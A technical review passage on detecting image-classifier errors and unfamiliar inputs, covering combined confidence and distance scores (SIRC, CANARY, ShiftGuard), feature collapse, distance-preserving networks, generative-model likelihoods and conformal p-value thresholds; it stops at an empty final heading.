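Two scores can both predict errors and still be no better together than one of them alone. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers, 800 with high confidence and 200 with low confidence. It is wrong on 5 per cent of the confident answers and 40 per cent of the others. A distance score labels 10 per cent of the confident answers and 80 per cent of the others as "far":

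| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 36 wrong of 720 (5%) | 4 wrong of 80 (5%) |
| Low confidence | 16 wrong of 40 (40%) | 64 wrong of 160 (40%) |
| All answers | 52 wrong of 760 (7%) | 68 wrong of 240 (28%) |

A classifier is wrong about four times as often when the input is far from the predicted class as when it is near, so distance is a useful warning if nothing else is available. But once an engineer knows the confidence, distance adds no information, because the error rate at each level of confidence is the same for near and far inputs. Using both can make the warnings worse. A rule that flags only low-confidence answers raises 200 alarms, 80 of them correct. Also flagging far inputs catches four more errors but raises 76 more false alarms.

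If all 40 wrong confident answers had instead been far from their predicted class, half of the 80 confident but far answers would have been wrong, and distance would have added a great deal. A score's value in a combination therefore depends on whether it can separate right from wrong answers of similar confidence, which the AUROC of the score used alone does not measure.

### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, wanted to reject both foreign inputs and misclassified familiar ones. They found that some OOD detectors do better at rejecting foreign inputs by doing worse at rejecting misclassified ones. In one test, energy separated foreign from familiar images better than softmax confidence did, because it rated misclassified familiar images as more familiar than softmax did. It was no better at separating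 foreign images from correctly classified ones.

Their rule, SIRC (softmax information retaining combination), therefore preserves the order given by confidence unless a second score is unusually low. If S₁ is softmax confidence and S₂ is the second score, the combined score is

C = −(1 − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))).

Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average S₂ of familiar images, and b to 1 divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 1, so a is 7 and b is 1. The table shows how S₂ affects the combined score of an answer with a confidence of 0.9. The last column gives the confidence that would produce the same combined score if S₂ were average.

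| Second score | Multiplier | Combined score | Equivalent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.002 | −0.100 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.05 | −0.105 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 2 | −0.200 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 8.4 | −0.839 | 0.20 |

Second scores in the normal range hardly change the ranking, but very low ones can outweigh high confidence. But if an answer's confidence rounds to exactly 1, its combined score is 0, the highest possible, whatever its second score. SIRC is therefore vulnerable to the rounding problem that Jaeger and colleagues found in their benchmark.

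Xia and Bouganis tried two options for the second score, neither of which depends on the predicted class. One is the sum of the absolute values of the embedding's coordinates. The other is the residual, the part of the embedding outside the main directions of the training data (a large residual counts as a low score). They expected neither score to separate right from wrong answers on familiar images. They tested SIRC with convolutional networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes, using nine collections of foreign images.

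For ResNet-50, the residual alone had an AUROC of 0.48 for separating correctly classified images from misclassified familiar ones, and an average of 0.58 for separating them from foreign images. Combining this weak score with softmax confidence raised the average AUROC for foreign images from 0.910 to 0.926. Across the three network designs, SIRC generally lowered the AUROC for misclassified familiar images by less than 0.002. The gain for foreign images varied greatly. On images of random noise, the AUROC rose from 0.89 to 0.98, but on frames from colonoscopy videos, where the residual alone was worse than chance, it fell from 0.958 to 0.955.

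Xia and Bouganis (2024), in *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, extended the rule to several second scores at once, because each score helped with only some foreign collections. The extended rule generally did better and gave more consistent gains. The 2022 tests used images from new classes, so they do not show how SIRC ranks right and wrong answers when the classes stay the same but the conditions change.

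### CANARY

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested combinations under covariate shift. Their method, CANARY, replaces SIRC's general feature score with the distance to the predicted class. It needs no retraining of the classifier and no shifted images, and works as follows:

1. Take the classifier's last embeddings of the training images that it labels correctly. Use PCA to find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and remove these from every embedding. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 of 768 dimensions.
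2. For a new image, remove the same directions and measure the distance to the 100th nearest training image in the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance to a percentile: the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert softmax confidence in the same way, to the share with no higher confidence. Low percentiles are warnings.
4. Combine the two percentiles as w × ln(confidence percentile) + (1 − w) × ln(distance percentile), and choose the weight w that ranks errors best on ordinary validation images.

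Suppose answer A has a confidence percentile of 0.30 and a distance percentile of 0.02, while answer B has 0.20 and 0.60. With w = 0.80, A's combined score is −1.75 and B's is −1.39, so A looks more likely to be wrong despite its higher confidence. With w = 0.95, the scores are −1.34 and −1.55, so B looks more likely to be wrong. An image farther from the predicted class than every validation image would have a distance percentile of 0, which has no logarithm, so the software needs to set a small positive minimum.

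The main directions are removed because they largely separate the classes, and the classifier has already used that information. Softmax confidence reduces the whole embedding to one number, so at any point in the 768-dimensional embedding of ViT-B/16, small movements in 767 independent directions leave confidence almost unchanged. Those directions might contain signs of an error, but only testing can show whether a given score detects them.

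Shin and Kim separately varied three parts of the distance score: the method of removing the main directions, the distance formula, and whether to compare an image with its predicted class or with all classes. For ViT-B/16, comparing an image with its predicted class raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 5.6 percentage points when the distance score was used alone. The removal method changed the AUROC by 2.1 points and the distance formula by 1.5.

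When Shin and Kim combined the distance score with softmax confidence, the 5.6-point advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. Confidence already contained most of the information that the score had gained from knowing the predicted class, as in the example of near and far answers. The predicted class still mattered on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers. There, the distance to the predicted class improved on confidence for every network, while the distance to all classes helped less and made the ranking worse for ViT-B/16.

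Another of their tests casts doubt on whether removing the main directions matters much. When they varied the number removed from none to 90 per cent of the dimensions, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021 for any network. For Swin-B, it changed by less than 0.001 when they removed between none and 512, while CANARY's gain over confidence was 0.0079. Shin and Kim explain that the combination discards the redundant information anyway. If so, most of the gain for Swin-B comes from the distance to neighbours in the predicted class, and removing the main directions is nearly optional.

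### The size of CANARY's gains

The main experiments tested five ImageNet classifiers on 77 shifted test sets each, for 385 cases in total. Seventy-five of the sets came from ImageNet-C, which has 15 kinds of image damage at five strengths. The other two were ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions such as paintings. CANARY did at least as well as softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 cases when measured by AURC minus its best possible value, and in 379 when measured by AUROC, where its largest loss was 0.0002.

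The average gains were small:

| Network | Weight on confidence | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, CANARY | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

A gain of 0.0088 means that, out of 10,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the combined score puts 88 more in the correct order. For ViT-B/16, the combined score puts only eight more in the correct order. The count of 382 is a poor measure of the size of the benefit, since it includes ties as successes. The cases are also far from independent, because ImageNet-C repeatedly damages the same original images. The count does show that CANARY rarely did any harm, which is plausible for a method that gives confidence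 between 70 and 95 per cent of the weight.

The gains were larger on some natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, CANARY raised the AUROC for EfficientNet-B4 from 0.813 to 0.841. On ObjectNet, which Shin and Kim excluded from the main comparison, it raised the AUROC for EfficientNet-B4 from 0.802 to 0.820 but made no measurable difference for ViT-B/16.

Shin and Kim found that CANARY helps most when softmax confidence ranks errors poorly on ordinary validation images. They tested this with two differently fine-tuned versions of ViT-B/16. For one version, confidence had an AUROC of 0.878 on ordinary images, and CANARY's average gain under shift was 0.0008. For the other, the AUROC was 0.865 and the average gain was 0.0042. An engineer could therefore roughly estimate the likely benefit before any shift occurs, although the pattern was observed in nine ImageNet networks and has no theoretical proof.

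Other scores sometimes did better than CANARY. On ImageNet-R, fDBD, the score based on distances to the class boundaries, had a higher AUROC than CANARY for all five networks. For ViT-B/16, its AUROC was 0.856, compared with 0.829 for CANARY and 0.827 for confidence. But elsewhere fDBD was as much as 0.066 below confidence. Trust Score had the best AUROC on ImageNet-A for ConvNeXt-B, at 0.734 compared with 0.712 for CANARY, but in its worst case it was 0.133 below confidence.

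SIRC with the residual matched or beat softmax confidence by AUROC in 215 of the 385 cases, and its largest loss was 0.039. The losses may occur because a large residual can accompany a correct answer under covariate shift, whereas SIRC was designed on the assumption that a large residual indicates a foreign image. SIRC and CANARY were practically tied for ResNet-50, so comparing an image with its predicted class does not always help.

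The distance in CANARY may also partly reflect which class the classifier predicted. Some classes have more varied embeddings than others, even among correctly classified images. Shin and Kim found that the more varied classes also tended to have more errors, with a rank correlation of 0.44 to 0.64 depending on the network. Images assigned to a varied class will tend to be farther from their neighbours, and the percentile step compares these distances with those of correct answers from all classes. Some of the gain could therefore come from flagging answers in difficult classes, whether or not the image itself is unusual.

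On CIFAR-100, Shin and Kim tested two other networks, each on 75 corrupted test sets. CANARY matched or improved on confidence in 136 of the 150 cases. Its average AUROC was 0.7959 for one network, compared with 0.7915 for confidence, and 0.7882 for the other, compared with 0.7871. fDBD did better on both networks, with about 0.80.

### ShiftGuard

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, found that adding distance to confidence made the ranking of errors clearly worse. The classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, was right on 92.92 per cent of the 10,000 test images. The distance score measured how far an image's embedding was from the average embedding of its predicted class, after rescaling each coordinate by its standard deviation. Gogulapati combined the scores using logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an error from their weighted sum.

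The table gives the AUROC for errors and the number of wrong answers among the 5,000 and 9,000 that each score rated most trustworthy.

| Score | AUROC | Errors in best 5,000 | Errors in best 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.923 | 8 | 283 |
| Distance to the predicted class | 0.822 | 48 | 461 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 282 |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 | 286 |

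Distance alone predicted errors far better than chance, but adding it to confidence and entropy reduced the AUROC by 0.042. Most of the harm was among the answers that should have been safest. In a system that accepted only the half of the answers ranked safest, adding distance would have quadrupled the number of errors.

This result applies only to familiar images. Despite its name, ShiftGuard was not tested on shifted data, and Gogulapati warns against reading the name as a claim about shift. The experiment also used only one training run of the network. Resampling the test images gave an interval of 0.035 to 0.049 for the loss in AUROC, but this interval does not account for how much the result might vary between training runs.

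The two methods differ in almost every part of their design:

| | CANARY | ShiftGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to | 100th nearest image of the predicted class | average of the predicted class |
| Embedding | last layer without its main directions | whole last layer |
| Scale of the scores | percentiles | standard deviations from the mean |
| Weights chosen to | rank errors well | fit the probability of error |
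| Labelled images for choosing weights | 50,000 | 1,000, including 76 errors |

The average of a class can be far from all of its members. If half the neutrophils in an embedding were at 0 and half at 10, the average would be at 5, and every correctly classified neutrophil would look equally far away. Distance to neighbours avoids this problem. The rank correlation between distance and confidence was only about 0.39, so the two scores were not duplicates. Gogulapati suggests that the variation in distance that confidence does not share may be mostly noise.

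The scale of the scores may have made that noise more harmful. Confidence averaged 0.981, with a standard deviation of 0.074, so two answers with confidences of 0.999 and 0.99 differ by only 0.12 standard deviations, although the second is ten times as likely to be wrong by the classifier's own estimate. In a weighted sum, an ordinary difference in distance can reverse their order. Percentiles spread out these crowded values. Gogulapati proposes crowding as a possible cause but did not test it, for example by combining ranks instead of scores.

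An experiment by Shin and Kim supports the idea that the method of combination matters. They combined the same distance-like score, the reconstruction error from a version of PCA, with the confidence of ViT-B/16 in two ways. With CANARY's weighted percentiles, the average AUROC was 0.849, slightly below the 0.854 of confidence alone. When they multiplied confidence by a factor that fell as the reconstruction error rose, the AUROC dropped to 0.752.

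An engineer could detect a loss like ShiftGuard's before using the combined score, because it occurred on familiar images. With 708 errors in the test, the resampling interval was about 0.007 either side of the estimate. With about 80 errors, it would be roughly three times as wide, or 0.02 either side. That would still reveal a loss of 0.042, so about 1,000 labelled images not used to fit the combination would probably have been enough.

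## Unfamiliar inputs that look familiar

Combining softmax confidence with a distance score helps only if at least one of them reacts to the unfamiliar input. Both often depend on the same embedding, so if that embedding places the input close to the training data, both may fail to give a warning.

Suppose a network tells cats from dogs by two measurements, how pointed the outline is and how long the snout is. Cats average 8 and 2, and dogs average 3 and 7. An aeroplane with a pointed nose and tail might score 8 and 3, only 1 away from the average cat. A third measurement, the amount of bare metal, would separate the aeroplane from every animal. But it would be zero for all the training images, so it cannot help tell cats from dogs, and training does not favour networks that compute it.

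Yucen Li and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make this a general objection. A distance score measures whether an input produces unusual features, and softmax confidence measures the network's uncertainty among the known classes. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. They conclude that a better score cannot fix this, because the problem is using a classifier trained only on the known classes.

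### Dogs among the cats

Yucen Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly classified 95 per cent of test images from these classes. But its embeddings of dog images overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537 for detecting the dogs. A classifier's confidence can also fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

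Yucen Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the embedding itself by training an "oracle" for each of four ImageNet networks. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and foreign embeddings, which a real detector would not have. It still could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder foreign collections, which suggests considerable overlap. Li and colleagues go too far in treating the remaining error as irreducible for any score based on those features, because a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary and a curved one might do better.

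Even when the embedding contains the right features, a detector may not identify them. When Yucen Li and colleagues used the foreign images to choose the best number of principal components for Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the choice did not transfer between sets of foreign images. For one vision transformer, using 32 components improved detection of ImageNet-OOD, a collection of objects from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but worsened detection of textures and wild species.

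### Larger models, hybrid scores and exposure to outliers

Larger networks trained on more varied data do better, because they learn features that the original task did not require. The table shows the share of foreign images that pass a softmax confidence threshold set to pass 95 per cent of ImageNet images. iNaturalist contains photographs of wild species.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures | iNaturalist |
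|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 71% | 74% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56% | 48% | 45% |

The second network, a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, still accepts about half of the foreign images. The average over 14 networks and the three collections was 66.5 per cent. The oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD fell very slowly as networks grew and was still above 5 per cent for the largest. Some of the apparent gains from scale arose because developers had already trained some of the best networks on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes.

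Yucen Li and colleagues also tested a hybrid score, adding Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence after putting both on a common scale. The sum helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If a dog and a cat have the same embedding, they get the same distance and the same confidence, so the sum cannot separate them.

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes on images from a chosen foreign set. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this improved the detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by over 10 per cent on images of the known classes that were corrupted or came from other collections. This is a serious drawback for anyone trying to avoid wrong answers, because the method creates errors on inputs that the original classifier would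 have labelled correctly.

How well an "anything else" class works also depends on the examples chosen for it. Yucen Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

They also reject epistemic uncertainty as a remedy. They argue that unlimited familiar data would remove all uncertainty about a model's parameters, and with it the model's epistemic uncertainty, even though foreign inputs would still exist. In their experiment with a linear last layer, more training data did make detection worse. But they assume that familiar data determine all the parameters. In Young's two-input example, unlimited data at 0 leave the hidden bit at 1 completely unknown, so a model that represented this bit would still have epistemic uncertainty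 there.

### Features that affect the answer

The strongest reply to Yucen Li and colleagues is that an error monitor needs only the features that affect the classifier's answer, since it does not have to detect every unfamiliar input.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, give an example that helps to test this reply. Two features, x₁ and x₂, usually lie within a few units of zero, and the label depends only on the sign of x₁, apart from occasional noise. A new input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1,000. If x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it, and an alarm would only discard a good answer. If x₂ is a medical measurement, the extreme value probably deserves attention.

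Some of the failures that Yucen Li and colleagues report may be harmless, as in the example of the planet's temperature. They tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A softmax confidence check accepted about 95 per cent of examples from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, which was not part of the model's training data. SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have labelled many of the accepted examples correctly, but the test did not count how many.

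The reply also applies to ambiguous images of familiar classes. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and confidence separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6, because it was low for both. A detector of foreign inputs should accept the ambiguous photographs, but an error monitor can reasonably flag the classifier's answers, since the classifier may name an object other than the one in the official label.

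But the reply fails for the dogs. The classifier mislabels every dog, and its answer depends on the features that dogs share with cats. If 900 cats and 100 dogs had identical embeddings, any score based on the embedding would have to reject all 900 correctly labelled cats to catch the 100 errors.

The reply is weak because the features that affect the classifier's answer may differ from those that affect the correct answer. This can matter even without new classes. Suppose every patient in a training set has a normal potassium level. The network can ignore potassium without losing accuracy, but an abnormal level in a later patient might change the correct diagnosis. This is covariate shift, because the rule that links measurements to diagnoses has not changed, but the network's embedding omits the potassium level that explains the error. An embedding from a separate model might retain it.

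### Feature collapse and distance-preserving networks

van Amersfoort and colleagues call it feature collapse when a network maps foreign inputs to the same representations as familiar ones. One remedy is to constrain the network so that different inputs stay apart. For any two inputs x and y with embeddings h(x) and h(y), the ideal constraint is

L₁‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − y‖,

with L₁ greater than zero. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing huge changes in the embedding. Mathematicians call such a map bi-Lipschitz.

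Van Amersfoort and colleagues' method, DUQ, replaces the softmax layer with one centre per class. The score for a class is exp(−m/(2σ²)), where m is the average squared difference between the coordinates of the input's representation and those of the centre, and σ is a chosen width. With σ = 0.1, the score is 0.78 when m is 0.005 and 0.02 when m is 0.08. The scores need not sum to 1, so an input can score low for every class.

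DUQ's training also includes a "two-sided" penalty, which discourages the sum of these scores from changing too slowly or too quickly as the input changes. On a small two-dimensional problem, DUQ was uncertain away from the training data with this penalty, but not with a version that discouraged only fast change. However, the penalty does not control every direction of change, and van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that collapse still seems mathematically possible.

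SNGP, from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), constrains each layer instead. Many networks use residual layers, which output x + g(x), the input plus a learned change. Spectral normalisation rescales the weights so that g can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most α. Two inputs at distance d then have outputs between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart. SNGP adds a Gaussian process as its last layer, so that its uncertainty increases with distance from the training data. DDU, the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, applies their density estimate to a network with the same kind of constraint.

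The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions* (2023) gives (1 − α)^(l−1) and (1 + α)^(l−1) as the limits on how much l layers can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs. With α = 0.5 and 11 layers, two inputs at distance 1 could be between 0.001 and 58 apart after the last layer.

Most image networks do not satisfy even these limits. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) proves that a network with downsampling layers, which reduce an image's resolution, cannot be bi-Lipschitz. It also says that developers usually get better results by allowing α to exceed 1, which also removes the guarantee. SNGP leaves batch normalisation, a common rescaling step, unconstrained. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021)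 found that these steps could stretch distances up to about 12-fold in trained networks.

Even a perfect guarantee would preserve distances between pixel values, which may have little to do with meaning. Brightening a photograph of a cat changes every pixel but not the correct label, while a small change around the face might turn the cat into another animal.

### Tests of the constrained networks

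Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested how well these methods separate right answers from wrong ones under covariate shift. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors. In the driving test, the network classifies every pixel of simulated street scenes that vary in time of day and rain. The ensemble consists of several separately trained networks.

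| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | training failed | training failed |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |

DDU did much worse than ordinary softmax entropy and fell below chance in the driving test, even though its network is designed to preserve distances. SNGP beat entropy on both sets of corrupted photographs and roughly matched it in the driving test. Postels and colleagues point out that, of the distance methods they tested, only SNGP derives its uncertainty from its class predictions. This agrees with the earlier comparisons, in which distance worked best when a score also used information about the classifier's decision.

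Strengthening the constraint did not reliably improve the ranking of errors for DUQ, SNGP or DDU, and Postels and colleagues suspect that pixel distances are the cause. DUQ's training failures on CIFAR-100 are also a practical problem, which Postels and colleagues attributed to unstable class centres. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reported similar trouble with DUQ on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but suggested that the gradient penalty was the cause.

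Later experiments on spectral normalisation give mixed results, mostly for OOD detection:

- In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024), it made almost no difference. A plain CIFAR-10 network detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.945 without it and 0.941 with it.
- *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) reports an overall improvement on CIFAR-10 in tests that included detecting misclassified images.
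- *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy* (2024) found that it could help when applied to selected layers but sometimes did harm when applied indiscriminately.
- *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) added it together with a residual connection. An ensemble's score for detecting house numbers rose from 0.544 to 0.628, but a score that used no labels remained worse than chance on the same images.

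SNGP also did well in a recent test. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, generated artificial target values for 13 real tabular data sets so that they could calculate how uncertain a model should be. Of the 17 methods tested, SNGP was one of the two whose estimates were closest to the calculated uncertainty. The task was regression, so the result does not establish whether preserving distances helps detect an image classifier's errors.

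An engineer can check for collapse directly. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) recommends withholding part of the training data and testing whether the network maps it onto the rest. For example, a blood-cell laboratory could leave out basophils and test whether the network maps them onto the neutrophils. The check covers only the kinds of input that the engineer thought to withhold.

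### Higher likelihood for foreign images

A generative model avoids one cause of feature collapse because it learns the distribution of whole images instead of the differences between classes. It can still give foreign images a high likelihood, although that likelihood is a probability density and should be low for them. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed this with Glow, a model that converts images into simpler vectors by reversible steps and can calculate the likelihood exactly. The table gives the average number of bits per pixel value, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

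| Training images | Familiar test images | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 pixel values, so the difference of about 1.07 bits per value adds up to roughly 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model behaved similarly, and averaging five Glow models barely changed the result. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

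Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to variance. The house numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, and foreign inputs have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The foreign inputs lie closer to the peak, so their average log density is higher by 0.375 per coordinate, even if the model is perfect. Turning images greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood, as this explanation predicts. Their mathematical analysis applies to a restricted version of Glow and relies on an approximation.

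A related explanation is that the densest region may contain almost none of the data. With 3,072 independent coordinates of standard deviation 1, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 55 from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore test whether the likelihood is typical of the training data, and flag values that are too high as well as too low. The test detected several of the foreign datasets that had caused trouble before, but it cannot distinguish foreign images from familiar ones when their likelihoods are the same.

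Typicality also depends on what one measures, so someone still has to decide which measurements matter. Yucen Li and colleagues point out that the centre of the bell curve looks very unusual when judged by its distance from zero, but normal when judged by the average of its coordinates.

Newer models still have this problem. Yucen Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. Using its training loss as an approximate likelihood, they detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on textures. The model could often reconstruct textures from noisy versions, although it had never trained on that texture collection.

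A density model that fits familiar inputs better can be worse at detecting foreign ones. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and foreign inputs one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. A density model correctly centred at 0 detects the foreign inputs with an AUROC of 0.86. Moving its centre far to the left makes it fit the familiar inputs very badly but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because larger values then always score as more foreign. Yucen Li and colleagues found a similar effect in ImageNet embeddings, where a Gaussian mixture got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD as they made it fit the familiar data less well.

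A likelihood estimated only from familiar inputs can miss unfamiliar ones, because the best detector is a density ratio, which depends on both the familiar and foreign distributions. The likelihood is also the same whichever answer the classifier gives, as are distances in a separate model's embedding.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

None of the images in these failures were designed to deceive the detector, and Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish their foreign data sets from adversarial inputs. A detector's measured performance cannot be interpreted the same way when there is an adversary, because density scores rely on the assumption that nobody chose the inputs to defeat them.

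Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of the foreign images in a test. If similar images arrive by chance, about one in a hundred will get through. If someone can choose images from the missed 1 per cent, all of them may get through, even though the detector and its AUROC are unchanged. Familiar-looking errors, where the input has high density but the classifier's answer is wrong, also stop being rare when someone searches for them.

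Early density detectors failed against attackers who adapted to them. A high AUROC on adversarial images is therefore weak evidence of security if the images were made to fool only the classifier. A security test has to include attackers who know about the detector and try to fool both it and the classifier.

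## Thresholds for single inputs and error rates for batches

A detector's score only ranks inputs, so engineers have to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. They can then use held-out data to predict how often the detector will raise one, if nobody is choosing inputs to defeat it.

### Alarms and base rates

Practitioners usually set the threshold at a quantile of the distance scores for familiar inputs that were not used in training. A threshold at the 95th percentile flags about 5 per cent of familiar inputs. Training inputs would give a misleadingly low threshold because they tend to lie closer to the stored data than new inputs do.

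This method needs no foreign inputs, but the share of alarms that are genuine depends on how common foreign inputs are. Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 images are foreign, and the detector catches 80 per cent of them with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Familiar | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All images | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

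Only 160 of the 650 flagged images, about a quarter, are foreign. If 20 per cent of the images were foreign, 80 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A stricter threshold also raises this share, but it misses more foreign images. A threshold at the 99th percentile would produce 98 false alarms, so if the detector then caught half of the foreign images, about half of its alarms would be correct.

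The detector does no better at finding errors. Suppose the foreign images all belong to new classes, and the classifier is wrong on 5 per cent of familiar images, regardless of their distance. The classifier then makes 690 errors, and the detector catches about 185 of them, or 27 per cent.

An engineer who can estimate the costs of abstaining and of an error can instead use Chow's rule, which is to abstain when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of abstaining. *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (Soen, Husain and colleagues, 2024) derives this rule as a special case of its method. If sending a cell to a technician costs a tenth as much as an error, the laboratory should withhold any answer with more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Applying the rule requires an estimate of that chance, which a quantile of a distance score does not provide.

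### Conformal p-values

A quantile from a limited number of held-out inputs is only an estimate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a correction that gives an exact guarantee. It uses a calibration set of n familiar inputs that played no part in fitting the detector. For a new input x,

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs at least as distant as x) / (n + 1).

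With 999 calibration images, of which 19 are at least as distant as the new one, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance of a p-value this low is 2 per cent. Flagging every input with p ≤ 0.05 therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent on average, even if the detector is too poor to catch many foreign inputs. The p-value is not the probability that the classifier's answer is right.

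The average here is over all the calibration sets a laboratory might have collected, but each laboratory has only one. With 100 calibration images and a target of 10 per cent, about one laboratory in 18 would have an actual false alarm rate above 15 per cent. The relative spread of actual rates across laboratories is roughly 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration inputs and α is the target rate, so lower targets require more data. Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 calibration inputs and a target of 1 per cent, the actual rate could still be above 1.5 per cent.

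One proposed correction raises the p-values so that the guarantee holds at every threshold for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90 per cent. With 1,000 calibration inputs, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. This reduces false alarms but also makes foreign inputs harder to detect.

An engineer can account for base rates by limiting the expected share of alarms that are false. For a target share α, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k inputs. Suppose ten images have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.02, 0.06 and six values above 0.1. With α = 0.1, the limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the procedure flags three images, while a fixed threshold of 0.1 would flag four.

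Bates and colleagues prove that this procedure works with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets. The procedure can require very small p-values when foreign inputs are rare. Flagging 160 of the 10,000 images in the earlier example with α = 0.1 requires p-values of at most 0.0016. P-values that small require at least 624 calibration images, and with exactly 624, each flagged image must be more distant than every calibration image.

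Conformal p-values are less reliable for deciding whether a whole batch is familiar. Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent, but conformal p-values are not, because they share a calibration set. If that set contains few distant images, all the p-values will tend to be too low. Bates and colleagues calculate that, for a large batch three times the size of the calibration set, a test meant to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time would give them 20.5 per cent of the time. They also provide a corrected version of the test.

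### Limiting the error rate of accepted answers

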